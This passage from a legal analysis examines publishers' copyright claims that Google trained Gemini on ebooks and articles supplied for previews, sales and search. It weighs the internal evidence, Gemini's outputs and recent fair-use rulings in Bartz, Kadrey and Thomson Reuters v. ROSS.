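Differences between the contracts could become a problem for the proposed class. If some publishers signed the 2010 addendum, others the 2019 terms and others private agreements, Google can argue that a court would have to decide separately whether each publisher gave permission. If no version mentions training, the plaintiffs would point that out in response.

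The governing-law clause may also vary between contracts. The two sides disagree over whether California or New York law governs theirs, and French publishers were to sign with Google's European head office in Ireland. Such a clause affects where the parties argue and which rules of interpretation a judge applies, but it does not by itself determine whether Google could train on the text.

### One novel and one article

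Much can depend on how Google obtained a book, and Scott Turow's *Innocent* is an example. Hachette's Grand Central imprint published the novel, the sequel to *Presumed Innocent*, in 2010. The plaintiffs do not say how Google obtained it, so the routes described below are only possibilities.

Google scans library hardcovers without any agreement with Hachette or Turow. If it later copies the scanned text for training, its defense is fair use.

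Hachette uploads the whole novel as a PDF for preview and lets readers browse 20 percent of it. Google indexes every page. If Google trains on this file, the first question is what the Partner Agreement lets it do with the whole text, including the 80 percent that readers never see. Hachette can withdraw the book from Google Books, but that would not remove a copy already in a training corpus.

To sell a novel as an ebook through Google, Hachette supplies an EPUB, sets the price and receives about 70 percent of each sale. Google will not sell the ebook without a preview, so the novel is also in Google Books, perhaps from the same file. A court would have to read the ebook terms together with the Partner Agreement. None of the payments that Google describes to publishers is for training.

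These routes can overlap. The common questions on a Google page for publishers once included whether Google would still scan a book at a library after the publisher had submitted it. On the same page, Google invited publishers to "upgrade" a book from snippets to sample pages, so a preview could also begin with a library scan.

The text of the novel is almost identical in each copy, so examining a finished model would be unlikely to show which one Google used. The plaintiffs reproduce a long summary of *Innocent* that Gemini wrote, but a model could have learned the plot from any of these copies, from a pirated one, or from reviews. The training files might be more useful, because a scan tends to contain misread words and page headings, and an ebook's copyright page often has its own ISBN, the number that identifies an edition. Google may have removed such traces when it cleaned the text,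 in which case its records of where each file came from would be the only good evidence.

Turow's company, S.C.R.I.B.E., owns the copyright, and Hachette publishes the novel under rights it received from the author's side. Google requires anyone who submits a book to have the right to do so, but Hachette could not give Google rights that Hachette itself did not have. If Turow's publishing contract did not include AI training, even a very broad license from Hachette for the preview file and the ebook might not protect Google against his company.

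The likely route for an Elsevier journal article is shorter. Elsevier puts the article on ScienceDirect, where readers need a subscription, and gives Google Scholar access to the full text. Google indexes it and shows a link to people who search for its subject. If Google then copied the stored text into a training corpus, that copy would fall under Count I. Elsevier would first have to show that the copy came from Scholar, and then what it had agreed to when it gave Google access. If Google instead scraped the article from a pirate site, the copy would fall under Count II, and Elsevier's arrangement with Scholar would be irrelevant.

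| Arrangement | Supplier | Stated purpose | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library Project | Libraries, which lend printed books | Search and short extracts | No agreement with the copyright owner, who can ask Google to exclude a book |
| Partner Program | Publishers and authors, who upload complete PDF or EPUB files | Previews and full-text search, in Google Books and web search | Readers can browse 20 to 100 percent; the publisher keeps its copyright and can remove a book at any time |
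| Google Scholar | Authors and publishers, who give access to the full text of articles | Search that sends readers to lawful copies | The plaintiffs say that training was not authorized; they do not say whether publishers sign an agreement |
| Google Play Books | Publishers and authors, who upload complete ebooks, preferably as EPUB files | Ebook sales and rentals | Direct agreement with Google; 30 days' notice to end the 2010 addendum; updated terms since 2019, with older terms still in force for some; publishers control copying limits and Book insights |

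## What is known about Google's use of these books in its models, 2021 to 2026

Google disclosed in its technical reports that it trained several early models on books, but not which books or where it got them. The evidence that any of these books were limited-purpose copies comes mainly from internal documents, which the plaintiffs quote in fragments.

### What Google published about its training data

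LaMDA, which Google presented in 2021, is the earliest model that the plaintiffs count as Gemini. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas, Hall and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's training data. Half of it came from conversations on public forums. C4, English Wikipedia and programming sites supplied 12.5 percent each, and other web pages made up the rest, with no category for books. If the data included novels, they probably came from the web pages and would fall under Count II, not Count I.

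Books had their own category in the training data for GLaM, a 2021 research model. *GLaM* (Du, Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) lists 390 billion tokens of books, with a 20 percent weight in the training mixture. That is about 3 million books, assuming 100,000 words per book and 1.3 tokens per word.

Few collections had as many as 3 million books. Books3, a pirated set that other AI developers used, had fewer than 200,000. Google had scanned more than 20 million books, so its own scans are an obvious possible source. But many of the scanned books were out of copyright, and Google could perhaps have found 3 million among those alone. A pirated collection could also have been large enough, since Hachette Book Group and the other plaintiffs put Z-Library's at more than 11 million books.

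In *PaLM* (2022), Chowdhery, Narang, Devlin and colleagues reported that English-language books made up 13 percent of a 780-billion-token dataset. That is about 101 billion tokens, or 780,000 books on the same assumptions. They based the dataset on those for LaMDA and GLaM, so the books may have come from the GLaM collection. *PaLM* does not name a source for the books.

Google gave less detail after that. The *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (2023) lists books among the sources of training data but doesn't give their share. The report on the first Gemini models, from that December, also lists books, along with web documents and code. The 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 mentions web documents and code but not books, though this omission doesn't show that Google had stopped using them. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has a category for datasets that Google acquires or generates in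 the course of its business. Files from the ebook store could fit that description, but so could almost any other data Google has.

The plaintiffs say that Google's head of AI told staff in early 2023 to stop sharing information about training data, and that Google then stopped publicly identifying any of its sources. The second claim is slightly overstated, because Google named books as a category twice more that year. But PaLM, from April 2022, was the last of these models for which Google published the share of training data that came from books.

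PaLM matters to Count I because it is one of the "early iterations" that the plaintiffs refer to in paragraph 61. Google has disclosed that it trained PaLM on books. The plaintiffs still have to show that some of those books were under copyright and came from the services they name.

### What the internal documents say about copyrighted books

The plaintiffs quote Google's internal documents in paragraphs 50, 60 and 61 of the complaint. They give no dates, titles or authors for these documents, and they often quote only part of a sentence.

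In paragraph 50, they quote a finding that "using only public domain books to train the model" led to lower scores on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. This is good evidence that Google compared the two kinds of training data. Somebody presumably trained at least one model on copyrighted books to make the comparison. That model could have been a small experimental one that Google never released, and the quotation does not show where the books came from.

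The next quotation comes closest of all to an admission that Google trained on protected books. According to the plaintiffs, Google's AI teams "chose to use copyrighted books" because leaving them out had a big effect on performance. But the writer refers to the teams as "they", so this may be a secondhand account of somebody else's decision. The quotation also ends before the model's name, so the plaintiffs supply "Gemini's" themselves, and they use "Gemini" for models going back to LaMDA.

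In the last quotation about books in paragraph 50, a writer says that a team wants large numbers of good books as soon as possible and calls their format "critical". This suggests that the team did not yet have the books it wanted, and that having them somewhere in the company was not enough. The remark about format could refer equally to the store's EPUB files, which have cleaner text than scans, or to ebooks that Google was thinking of buying or licensing.

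### The warnings about Google Play Books

Paragraph 60 deals more directly with limited-purpose copies. The plaintiffs say Google "flagged internally" that using "Publisher Provided" copyrighted books from Google Play Books was "highly problematic for Google". If the quotation is fair, someone at the company had considered using these files for an AI project and seen a serious problem with it.

The plaintiffs describe that project only as using the books "in connection with its AI", which could mean training but could also mean a feature that answers readers' questions about an ebook. Even if the writer meant training, the warning doesn't show that Google went ahead, and it could be why Google decided not to.

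The second warning is clearly about training. The writer expected book publishers to see "LLM [large language model] training on their books as copyright infringement" and thought they might withdraw their books from the store or sue. The writer was predicting the publishers' reaction, not agreeing with it. The plaintiffs present this as a warning about "secretly" training on the store's books, but that word does not appear in the quoted text.

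They also quote three "issues" from internal analyses of using Google Play Books for training:

- "Restrictive licenses" for certain partner books. This supports the allegation that some agreements limited what Google could do, but not that all of them did.
- Publishers' sensitivity about training on their data. This shows that Google expected objections, which would matter commercially even if it had every right to train.
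- "Heightened risk around fair use defenses". Somebody evidently thought a fair-use defense would be weaker for these books than for some other material, perhaps web pages or library scans. The legal weight of such knowledge is a separate question, but the phrase does suggest that Google expected to need the defense.

All the warnings in paragraph 60 concern Google Play Books. The plaintiffs quote nothing similar about Google Scholar or the library scans, so they offer much less evidence for Elsevier's journal articles than for Hachette's ebooks.

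### The remark about data Google already possessed

The plaintiffs cite a remark by Gemini's lead engineer, whom they do not name, as evidence that Google went ahead despite the warnings. They say he was explaining why Google made unauthorized copies when he said, "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess."

The remark is good evidence of a general attitude to licensing. At least one senior engineer saw no reason for Google to pay again for a file it already had. The remark also fits the allegation about the store better than the one about piracy, because Google plainly had the publishers' ebooks.

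But the quoted words do not mention books, and Google has a lot of other data, including its copies of web pages. They also don't show what the engineer thought Google was allowed to do. He may have meant that Google could use its data without permission, or that its existing agreements already gave it permission. The question he was answering would probably make this clearer, but the plaintiffs don't include it.

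Together, the quotations make it likely that Google trained on copyrighted books and seriously considered using the ones in its store. One can reasonably infer that it trained on the store's files, but the quotations contain no direct statement that it did.

### Testing the estimate of "$10Bs-$100Bs"

One of the warnings about Google Play Books included an estimate of "$10Bs-$100Bs in potential fines", or tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The plaintiffs do not explain how Google calculated this, but readers can check the figures against statutory damages for different numbers of works.

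| Works infringed | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each (willful only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (the sample titles) | $12,750 | $510,000 | $2.55 million |
| 100,000 | $75 million | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| 1 million | $750 million | $30 billion | $150 billion |
| 5 million | $3.75 billion | $150 billion | $750 billion |

Reaching $10 billion would take more than 13 million works at the minimum award, about 333,000 at $30,000 each, or about 67,000 at $150,000 each. Reaching $100 billion would take ten times as many.

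Google's store is big enough for these numbers to be realistic, since Book insights alone covers more than a million of its ebooks. Across a million works, $10 billion would be $10,000 each, well within the ordinary range, while $100 billion would be $100,000 each, which a court could award only if it found the infringement willful. Reaching the top of the estimate would therefore require willful infringement, several million works, or a different kind of penalty.

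The word "fines" leaves that last possibility open, because fines, unlike statutory damages, go to governments rather than copyright owners. The plaintiffs mention a €250 million fine against Google abroad over its use of news content, but that is far below the estimate. European competition law allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had its first $100 billion quarter in 2025, that could mean roughly $40 billion. It would be hard for fines to reach hundreds of billions, so the writer probably meant copyright damages and used the word loosely.

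The real exposure would be smaller than the number of titles in the store suggests, because copyright owners generally cannot get statutory damages for works they registered too late, and some of the store's ebooks are out of copyright. The estimate shows that somebody at Google thought the risk could be enormous, but not how many books Google copied, since a person assessing a proposal would do the same calculation before Google copied anything.

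### Where the quotations probably came from

The publishers quoted these documents on the day they sued, before they could have demanded evidence from Google in their own case. The documents most likely came from the California case, in which authors and artists had been collecting documents and questioning Google employees.

The authors and artists set out much of that evidence in October 2025, when they asked the judge to let them sue on behalf of a whole class. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (Weaver, Saveri and colleagues, 2025) is public only in a version with most of the important passages blacked out, including any quotations about books that appear in the New York complaint. But some of the legible wording matches that complaint. The lawyers introduce a blacked-out warning from Geoffrey Hinton, whom they describe as "Google's early AI developer".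 In the New York complaint, the publishers attribute a quotation about competition overriding ethics to "one of Google's early AI developers".

The remark about deals also has a likely source, a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) of Andrew Dai, whom Weaver and colleagues call "Gemini lead engineer". They cite the deposition repeatedly, once just after saying that there was "no license for AI use". Dai also co-wrote the GLaM paper, so it would have been natural to ask him about books. If the remark is from his deposition, it is sworn testimony rather than a casual message, though it is only one answer from a longer exchange. The publishers may have worked from a less redacted version of these papers that became public later.

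The redactions also hide the names of Google's main sources of books. The lawyers proposed a class of book owners with three subclasses, one for pirated books and two for books that Google "acquired via the [redacted]". Elsewhere they refer to three primary sources of high-quality content, whose names are also redacted.

"Library Project" and "Partner Program" would both fit after "via the", but so would other names. The lawyers' objection that there was no license "for AI use" is a better clue, because it makes most sense if Google had a license for some other use. They add that without the lawsuit "they may be in the dark about whether it is happening at all", where "they" apparently means the owners of the works. Read this way, the passage is close to the publishers' allegation about limited-purpose copies, but this reading is still a guess about hidden text, and that text is one side's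 argument.

*Judge Lee allows provisional sealing of exhibits for class certification* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, explains that Judge Eumi Lee let both sides file their papers provisionally under seal. They were to ask later for permission to keep particular passages secret. The redactions therefore don't mean that a judge had found the passages too sensitive to publish.

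The legible text shows that Weaver and colleagues excluded from their class any works that Google had an express license to use in its AI products, so Google had evidently made such agreements for some material. They also cite "data cards and data approvals for models", which suggests that Google recorded what went into each model and had a process for approving it. Such records could show which copy of a book Google used, which the quotations in the New York complaint cannot. Weaver and colleagues also say that their experts developed a way to identify particular works in samples of the training data.

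### Copying a dataset without training on it

Google and the California plaintiffs also disputed whether copying a dataset for possible training counts as using it, in a joint letter to the magistrate judge, *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Saveri, Sampson and colleagues, 2025). The datasets in question were taken from the web, and neither side named Google Books, but the same question arises for a file copied from the ebook store.

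Google had already provided 19 datasets, totaling more than 1.5 petabytes. The authors and artists wanted more, including Common Crawl and three versions of FineWeb, a cleaned-up dataset based on it. They relied on testimony from Li Xiao, a Google employee, that the company's Core Data Acquisition team "ingested" these datasets and made them available to Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. They considered ingestion the first step of infringement.

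Google replied that "availability is not training use". It pointed out that Xiao did not work at DeepMind and had repeatedly said he did not know what DeepMind trained on. It also described an internal document in which somebody proposed using most of the disputed datasets in the future. According to Google, nobody approved the proposal, and the document stated that the datasets had not been used. Google acknowledged training on only one of the disputed datasets, whose name is blacked out, for the second and third versions of Gemini.

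If Google's account is right, the warnings about Google Play Books call for the same caution. One team at Google can collect data, or write a document about using it, without another team training a model on it. To prove that Google trained on the books, the publishers would need evidence from the people who chose each model's data or from the data cards.

Google's argument also helps explain why the publishers wrote Count I as they did. In California, Google said the authors could not complain about ingestion alone because they had defined their class around works "used by Google to train" its models. Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Judge Lee had already dropped ten of Google's 16 AI products from that case because the plaintiffs had not alleged that their works were in the training data. Count I avoids this difficulty because it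 might be enough for the publishers to show that a data team copied the store's files.

### How Google has answered

Google responded to the New York suit four days after the publishers filed it, in a filing to the California court. Google (2026) promised to address the new case "in due course" and did not discuss the quotations. Most of the filing was about Google's effort to make the publishers pay its legal costs from their abandoned attempt to join the California case.

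Google's general position on training data was already on record in a January 2026 filing defending its expert witnesses. Google (2026) quoted one of them, the economist Ryan Sullivan, as understanding that the company considers its access to and use of training materials legitimate, "both as fair use and licensed as applicable". The phrase "licensed as applicable" could support an argument that some of the books came with permission to train, but Google did not identify any such books in the filing.

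Google made a similar argument in court that February. Miller (2026), in *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*, reports that Google told Judge Lee it had acquired the books and images legitimately. Google also argued that it did not need individual permission to use content that people had uploaded to its services, according to Courthouse News Service's *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026). Publishers upload their files to the Partner Program and Google Play Books, so this argument could extend to those files. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) describes the licenses at issue as covering content across Google's many platforms, which could include videos and photographs as well as novels.

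Google neither admitted nor denied training on publishers' files in any of these statements. Saying that it acquired a book legitimately does not answer the publishers' main complaint, because they agree that Google obtained the ebooks lawfully.

Google has been more specific about the web data. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *The shadowy allegations v. Google asserted by book authors, now publishers* (2026) reports that Google admitted creating C4 and Infiniset, the dataset behind LaMDA, but said it did not know enough to confirm or deny other allegations about them. The post also offers a long-held hunch, which it says is unconfirmed, that Google didn't need pirate libraries because it had scanned 40 million books itself. If the hunch is right, it would weaken the suspicion that Google sought out pirated books but strengthen the one behind Count I.

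The California case is unlikely to produce much new evidence for now. Judge Lee paused the exchange of evidence in February 2026 until she decides whether the case can proceed as a class action, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*.

### What Gemini's own output can prove

The plaintiffs also cite text that Gemini generated. In one example, Gemini produced details and quotations from *The Fifth Season*, a fantasy novel by N.K. Jemisin that Hachette publishes. When a user asked where they came from, Gemini replied that they came "directly from my internal training data" and that this data included the content of the novel.

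This is weak evidence, because a language model has no list of its training files to consult. It answers questions about its own training as it answers any other, by producing likely text, and a confident "yes" is a likely reply to a leading question. The plaintiffs also reproduce part of the "thinking" that Gemini 3 displayed before answering, which referred to "the full text or sufficient extracts" of the novel. The plaintiffs need to establish that Google used the full text rather than extracts, and this wording covers both.

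Gemini's responses about an economics textbook are much better evidence. The plaintiffs first asked for a table of contents for "a principles of economics textbook", without naming an author. Gemini began to reproduce, almost word for word, the table of contents of N. Gregory Mankiw's *Principles of Economics*, which Cengage publishes. That alone proves little, since bookshops and course websites often post a textbook's chapter titles.

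They then asked Gemini to write the section called "Our First Model: The Circular-Flow Diagram". In the excerpt they reproduce, more than 200 words match Mankiw's text almost exactly. The few differences include "and inventing" at the end of a list of economic activities where Mankiw has "and so on", "the circular-flow diagram" in place of "a circular-flow diagram", and an added subheading.

Coincidence cannot explain a match of that length. If anyone writing about this subject had an 80 percent chance of choosing Mankiw's next word each time, the chance of matching 200 words in a row would be 0.8^200, or about 4 in 100 billion billion. Gemini must have had access to the passage, either in its training data or, if it could search the web during the test, on a web page. Training is the more likely explanation, because researchers have repeatedly shown that language models memorize passages,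 especially ones that appear many times in the data.

But popular textbook passages appear in many places. Students and teachers copy them into notes and slides, and publishers often keep the same paragraphs from one edition to the next. The book was also in Z-Library, and may have entered C4 from there. The plaintiffs say C4 also included works from Scribd, a subscription library that was the third-largest site in the dataset. A model trained on any of these copies could produce the same paragraphs.

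The date of the output also makes Count I harder to prove. The plaintiffs allege that Google used limited-purpose copies for early versions of its models, but the "thinking" excerpt comes from Gemini 3, released in November 2025. By then Google could have obtained the same text from other sources, including some it had licensed. So even if the Mankiw passage proves that Google trained a model on the textbook, it does not show that the text came from a file Cengage had supplied for previews or sale.

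## How courts treated the source of training copies in 2025 and 2026

If Google did train Gemini on a publisher's own file, how much that matters depends on how courts treat the source of a training copy. Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about this in June 2025, in rulings two days apart. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia became the first to rule on AI training and fair use, in a case about a legal search tool.

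### Bought books and pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024, three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had collected books in two ways. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, including at least five million from Library Genesis, or LibGen. Later it spent millions of dollars on printed books, many of them secondhand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find the books.

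Anthropic put the files into a central library that it meant to keep permanently, and copied selected books from there into its training datasets. It kept books in the library even after deciding not to train on them.

On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that he analyzed the training separately from the storage of pirated copies. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books. They objected that it would produce competing ones, but Alsup thought this no different from teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to more competing books.

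Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was fair for a different reason. Anthropic owned each printed copy and replaced it with one digital copy, which it did not share outside the company. He treated this as a change of format that saved space and made the text searchable. His reasoning depended on Anthropic owning the paper book and destroying it, so it does not obviously extend to a company that holds someone else's ebook under a license.

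Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic argued that the training justified the downloads, but he doubted that any company could show that pirating a book it could have bought was "reasonably necessary" to a later fair use. Buying a copy afterwards would not remove the liability, though it might reduce the damages.

Anthropic therefore won on training but still faced a trial over how it had acquired the books. Count I seems designed to produce the same kind of split result. In Anthropic's case, though, the split had a basis in the facts, because the company wanted a general library, including books it might never use for training, and so the library had a purpose separate from training. If a company copied a file only to train on it and then deleted the copy, a judge would have less reason to treat the acquisition as a separate use.

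### What Anthropic paid

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to represent a class of copyright owners whose books were in LibGen or a second pirate collection. He limited the class to works registered early enough to qualify for statutory damages. Before trial, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. A California federal judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the class's lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

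The settlement covered roughly 480,000 works, which comes to about $3,100 per work, or $2,900 after the lawyers' fees. Reports usually gave the figure as $3,000. If an author and a publisher both have rights in a book, they share the payment.

The minimum statutory award of $750 per work would have totaled about $360 million, and the maximum for willful infringement about $72 billion. Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and about 2 percent of the maximum.

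Anthropic paid the $3,000 per book for downloading pirated copies, so the figure is not a market price for training on a book. The settlement gave it no license for future training. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, and the owners kept any claims over what Claude might produce. Because Anthropic settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's decision to judge the library separately from the training.

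### Pirated copies in Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on June 25, 2025, in a suit against Meta by thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz. His order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), describes how Meta first tried to license books for its Llama models. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But Meta found that authors, not publishers, generally held the right to license books for AI training, and only one publisher proposed a price.

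Meta downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to test whether the books were useful for training, and planned to license those books or similar ones if they were. In the spring of 2023, after the question was escalated to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. It stopped seeking licenses after confirming that LibGen contained most of the books certain publishers could offer. In all, it downloaded at least 666 copies of the thirteen authors' books.

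The authors argued that Meta could not claim fair use because it had started from pirated copies. Chhabria answered that this assumed the conclusion, since a fair-use analysis determines whether the copying was unlawful. He also declined to follow a 1992 appeals court ruling that suggested a fair user must start with an authorized copy.

However, Chhabria did not accept Meta's view that the source was irrelevant. It could be evidence of bad faith, though courts disagree about whether bad faith counts in fair use. Chhabria thought it should not count for much, because a copier's motives do not affect whether the new product replaces the book. The source could also matter if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites, for instance by bringing them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of this.

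Chhabria disagreed with Alsup mainly about whether to judge the download of a book separately from its use in training. He agreed that the two were different uses, but wrote that a court must consider the download "in light of its ultimate, highly transformative purpose". He cited the Second Circuit's 2015 ruling, in which the judges assessed Google's scans by the search tool Google built from them. He concluded that the download was transformative because the training was.

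The authors also complained that Meta had made copies it never used for training. Chhabria found no evidence of this and treated the October 2022 test download as a reasonable first step toward training. He added that, in any case, fair use does not require a company to make as few copies as possible. By that reasoning, a developer that copied and tested a collection but decided not to use it might still have a fair use defense.

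The rulings differ partly because the facts did. All the Meta downloads that the plaintiffs identified were for training, while Anthropic was also building a general library. But Chhabria expressly noted that his conclusion was contrary to Alsup's. Both were trial judges in the same district, and neither ruling binds the other judges there.

Chhabria relied on the Google Books ruling when he assessed the downloads, but he rejected Meta's argument, based on the same ruling, that the company had copied only unprotected information. He reasoned that a book search works just as well on gibberish, while a language model needs well-written text, so Meta had used the authors' expression. The second fair-use factor, the nature of the work, therefore favored the authors, though it carried little weight.

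### Market dilution

Meta won mainly because the authors failed to prove harm to the market for their books. They argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of their books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of license fees for AI training. Chhabria rejected this as circular because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee for that use, so if courts counted the fee, the owner would always win on market harm.

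He was much more interested in an argument the authors hardly made, which he called market dilution. A model trained on books can help people produce enormous numbers of new books, which may take sales from human authors even if none copies a protected sentence.

Chhabria expected the effect to vary by type of book. He thought readers who want an Agatha Christie novel would probably still buy one, but machine-written books could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He considered ordinary romance and spy novels more vulnerable than classics such as *The Catcher in the Rye*, and was unsure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He also called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren inapt, because one person using a model can generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time.

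One objection to the theory is that copyright protects an author's expression, and a new spy novel does not infringe an old one by competing with it. Chhabria would answer that the infringement is the copying done in training, and that the competing novels are relevant only as its effect on the market. That answer is coherent, but it makes an author's case hard to prove. The author would need evidence that AI-written books had reduced sales, or would reduce them, and that training on copyrighted books had contributed. If a model could write equally good spy novels without training on any copyrighted ones, the copying would have caused little of the harm.

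Dilution also depends little on where a copy came from. A machine-written romance takes the same sales from human authors whether the developer trained on pirated novels, bought ones or files that publishers supplied. Proving that the developer misused a supplied file therefore doesn't help a copyright owner show dilution.

Because the thirteen authors offered no evidence of dilution, Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment on the training claim, deciding it without a trial. He stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful, and wrote that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances. His decision applies only to those thirteen authors because he had not certified a class. He expected that a developer that lost on fair use would usually have to pay for a license rather than stop training on the works.

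The ruling left open one claim, the authors' allegation that Meta distributed their books when it downloaded the collections with BitTorrent. This file-sharing software by default uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest, and distribution is a separate right from reproduction.

The authors later asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair-use decision, pointing to differing rulings on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. A Ninth Circuit decision would bind federal judges in California, who can otherwise choose between Alsup's approach and Chhabria's.

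### A rival search tool in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The third case began earlier and concerns a simpler kind of AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors add headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to court opinions. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted to let lawyers search opinions by asking questions in ordinary English. Thomson Reuters refused to license its material to ROSS. As the law professor Matthew Sag recounts in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), ROSS then bought training material from another company, LegalEase.

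LegalEase sold ROSS about 25,000 "Bulk Memos" built from Westlaw headnotes, according to the US District Court for the District of Delaware in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Each memo contained a legal question based on a headnote and four to six passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered the question. For example, a headnote about when a landlord must repair a heater could become a question on the same point, and the best answer would often be the passage Westlaw had linked to that headnote.

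Judge Stephanos Bibas had at first left fair use for a jury, but he changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters. The Third Circuit upheld his decision on September 29, 2026. In an opinion by Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, the court held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the opinion in detail.

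ROSS mainly argued that its users never saw a headnote, only passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. The judges agreed that this was arguably a slight difference, but focused on the training's purpose. Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product that did the same, so its use was "minimally transformative, at best". The judges distinguished this from Google's book search, which served a different purpose from reading and could even lead people to buy the books. ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

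ROSS also could have written its training questions from the roughly ten million court opinions it held. Using the headnotes was merely quicker, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying". ROSS argued that it had taken just 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not persuade the court, because each headnote was a complete work and ROSS had not needed any of them. The second fair use factor slightly favored ROSS because the headnotes were published and largely factual, but market harm favored Thomson Reuters.

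How ROSS got the material played only a small part in the outcome. Thomson Reuters had argued that ROSS acted in bad faith by going to LegalEase for content it had been refused, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026). In the footnote on good faith that Brinsa describes, the judges discussed ROSS's own attempts to get into Westlaw. ROSS had tried to use the login of a law firm that had invested in it, after hearing that this would break Westlaw's terms. One employee had asked about an account while posing as a solo lawyer, and another had used a student account while hiding that he worked for a competitor. The judges wrote that this conduct counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters.

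The student account is the closest these three cases come to a limited-purpose copy. Westlaw presumably provided the account for study, and a ROSS employee used it for a rival business. But the judges treated this as evidence of ROSS's conduct, and the case was decided on headnotes that ROSS had obtained through LegalEase.

Montgomery-Reeves's reasoning is closer to Chhabria's than to Alsup's, because she and Chhabria both judged an early copy by the product it was meant to serve. This approach helped Meta, whose models do many things that a novel does not, but it hurt ROSS. Chhabria had allowed for such a result in a footnote, which said that training a model designed to produce competing works could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one.

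The Third Circuit called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", as Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports, and made clear that it was not deciding a case about generative AI. ROSS's system found existing passages and did not generate text. Still, copyright lawyers expected parties in the pending AI suits to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

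Advocates on both sides have reason to emphasize the ruling's reach. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's analysis threatens developers of generative models. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court did a disservice to fair use and misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The merger dispute concerns short, factual summaries of the law, so that criticism matters much less for novels. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in New York or California.

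### The Copyright Office on unlawful access

The Copyright Office addressed pirated sources in its May 2025 report, about six weeks before Alsup ruled. It reasoned that copyright owners may control access to their works even when someone wants a copy for a fair use. It therefore concluded that knowingly training on pirated or illegally accessed works should count against the developer "without being determinative". The Office gave the source more weight than Chhabria did, since he wanted evidence that the downloads had helped the pirates, but less than Alsup, who rejected fair use for pirated library copies almost entirely.

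The office also disagreed with Alsup and Chhabria about lost license fees. It thought these should count wherever a market for training licenses exists or is likely to develop, whereas both judges held that authors had no right to that market. It agreed with Chhabria on dilution, though it acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory".

Its warning about illegal access fits pirated books, or articles taken from behind a paywall, better than files that an owner has supplied.

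### Files that the owner supplied for another purpose

In Bartz, Kadrey and ROSS, the copyright owners had not dealt with the developer at all, had sold it a printed book through the ordinary trade, or had refused it a license. None of the cases concerned a file that the owner had given the developer for some other service, so the judges had no reason to decide how much a limited permission weighs against fair use.

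A suit over GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, comes closer. In 2022, several programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI for training the assistant on code they had posted to GitHub, a website for storing and sharing software. They had given GitHub their work for one service, and they say the companies used it for another. But they sued under their open-source licenses and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and did not claim that the copying itself infringed their copyrights, so the trial judge did not have to decide whether the training was fair use. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear an appeal on whether that act applies only when the copy is identical to the original.

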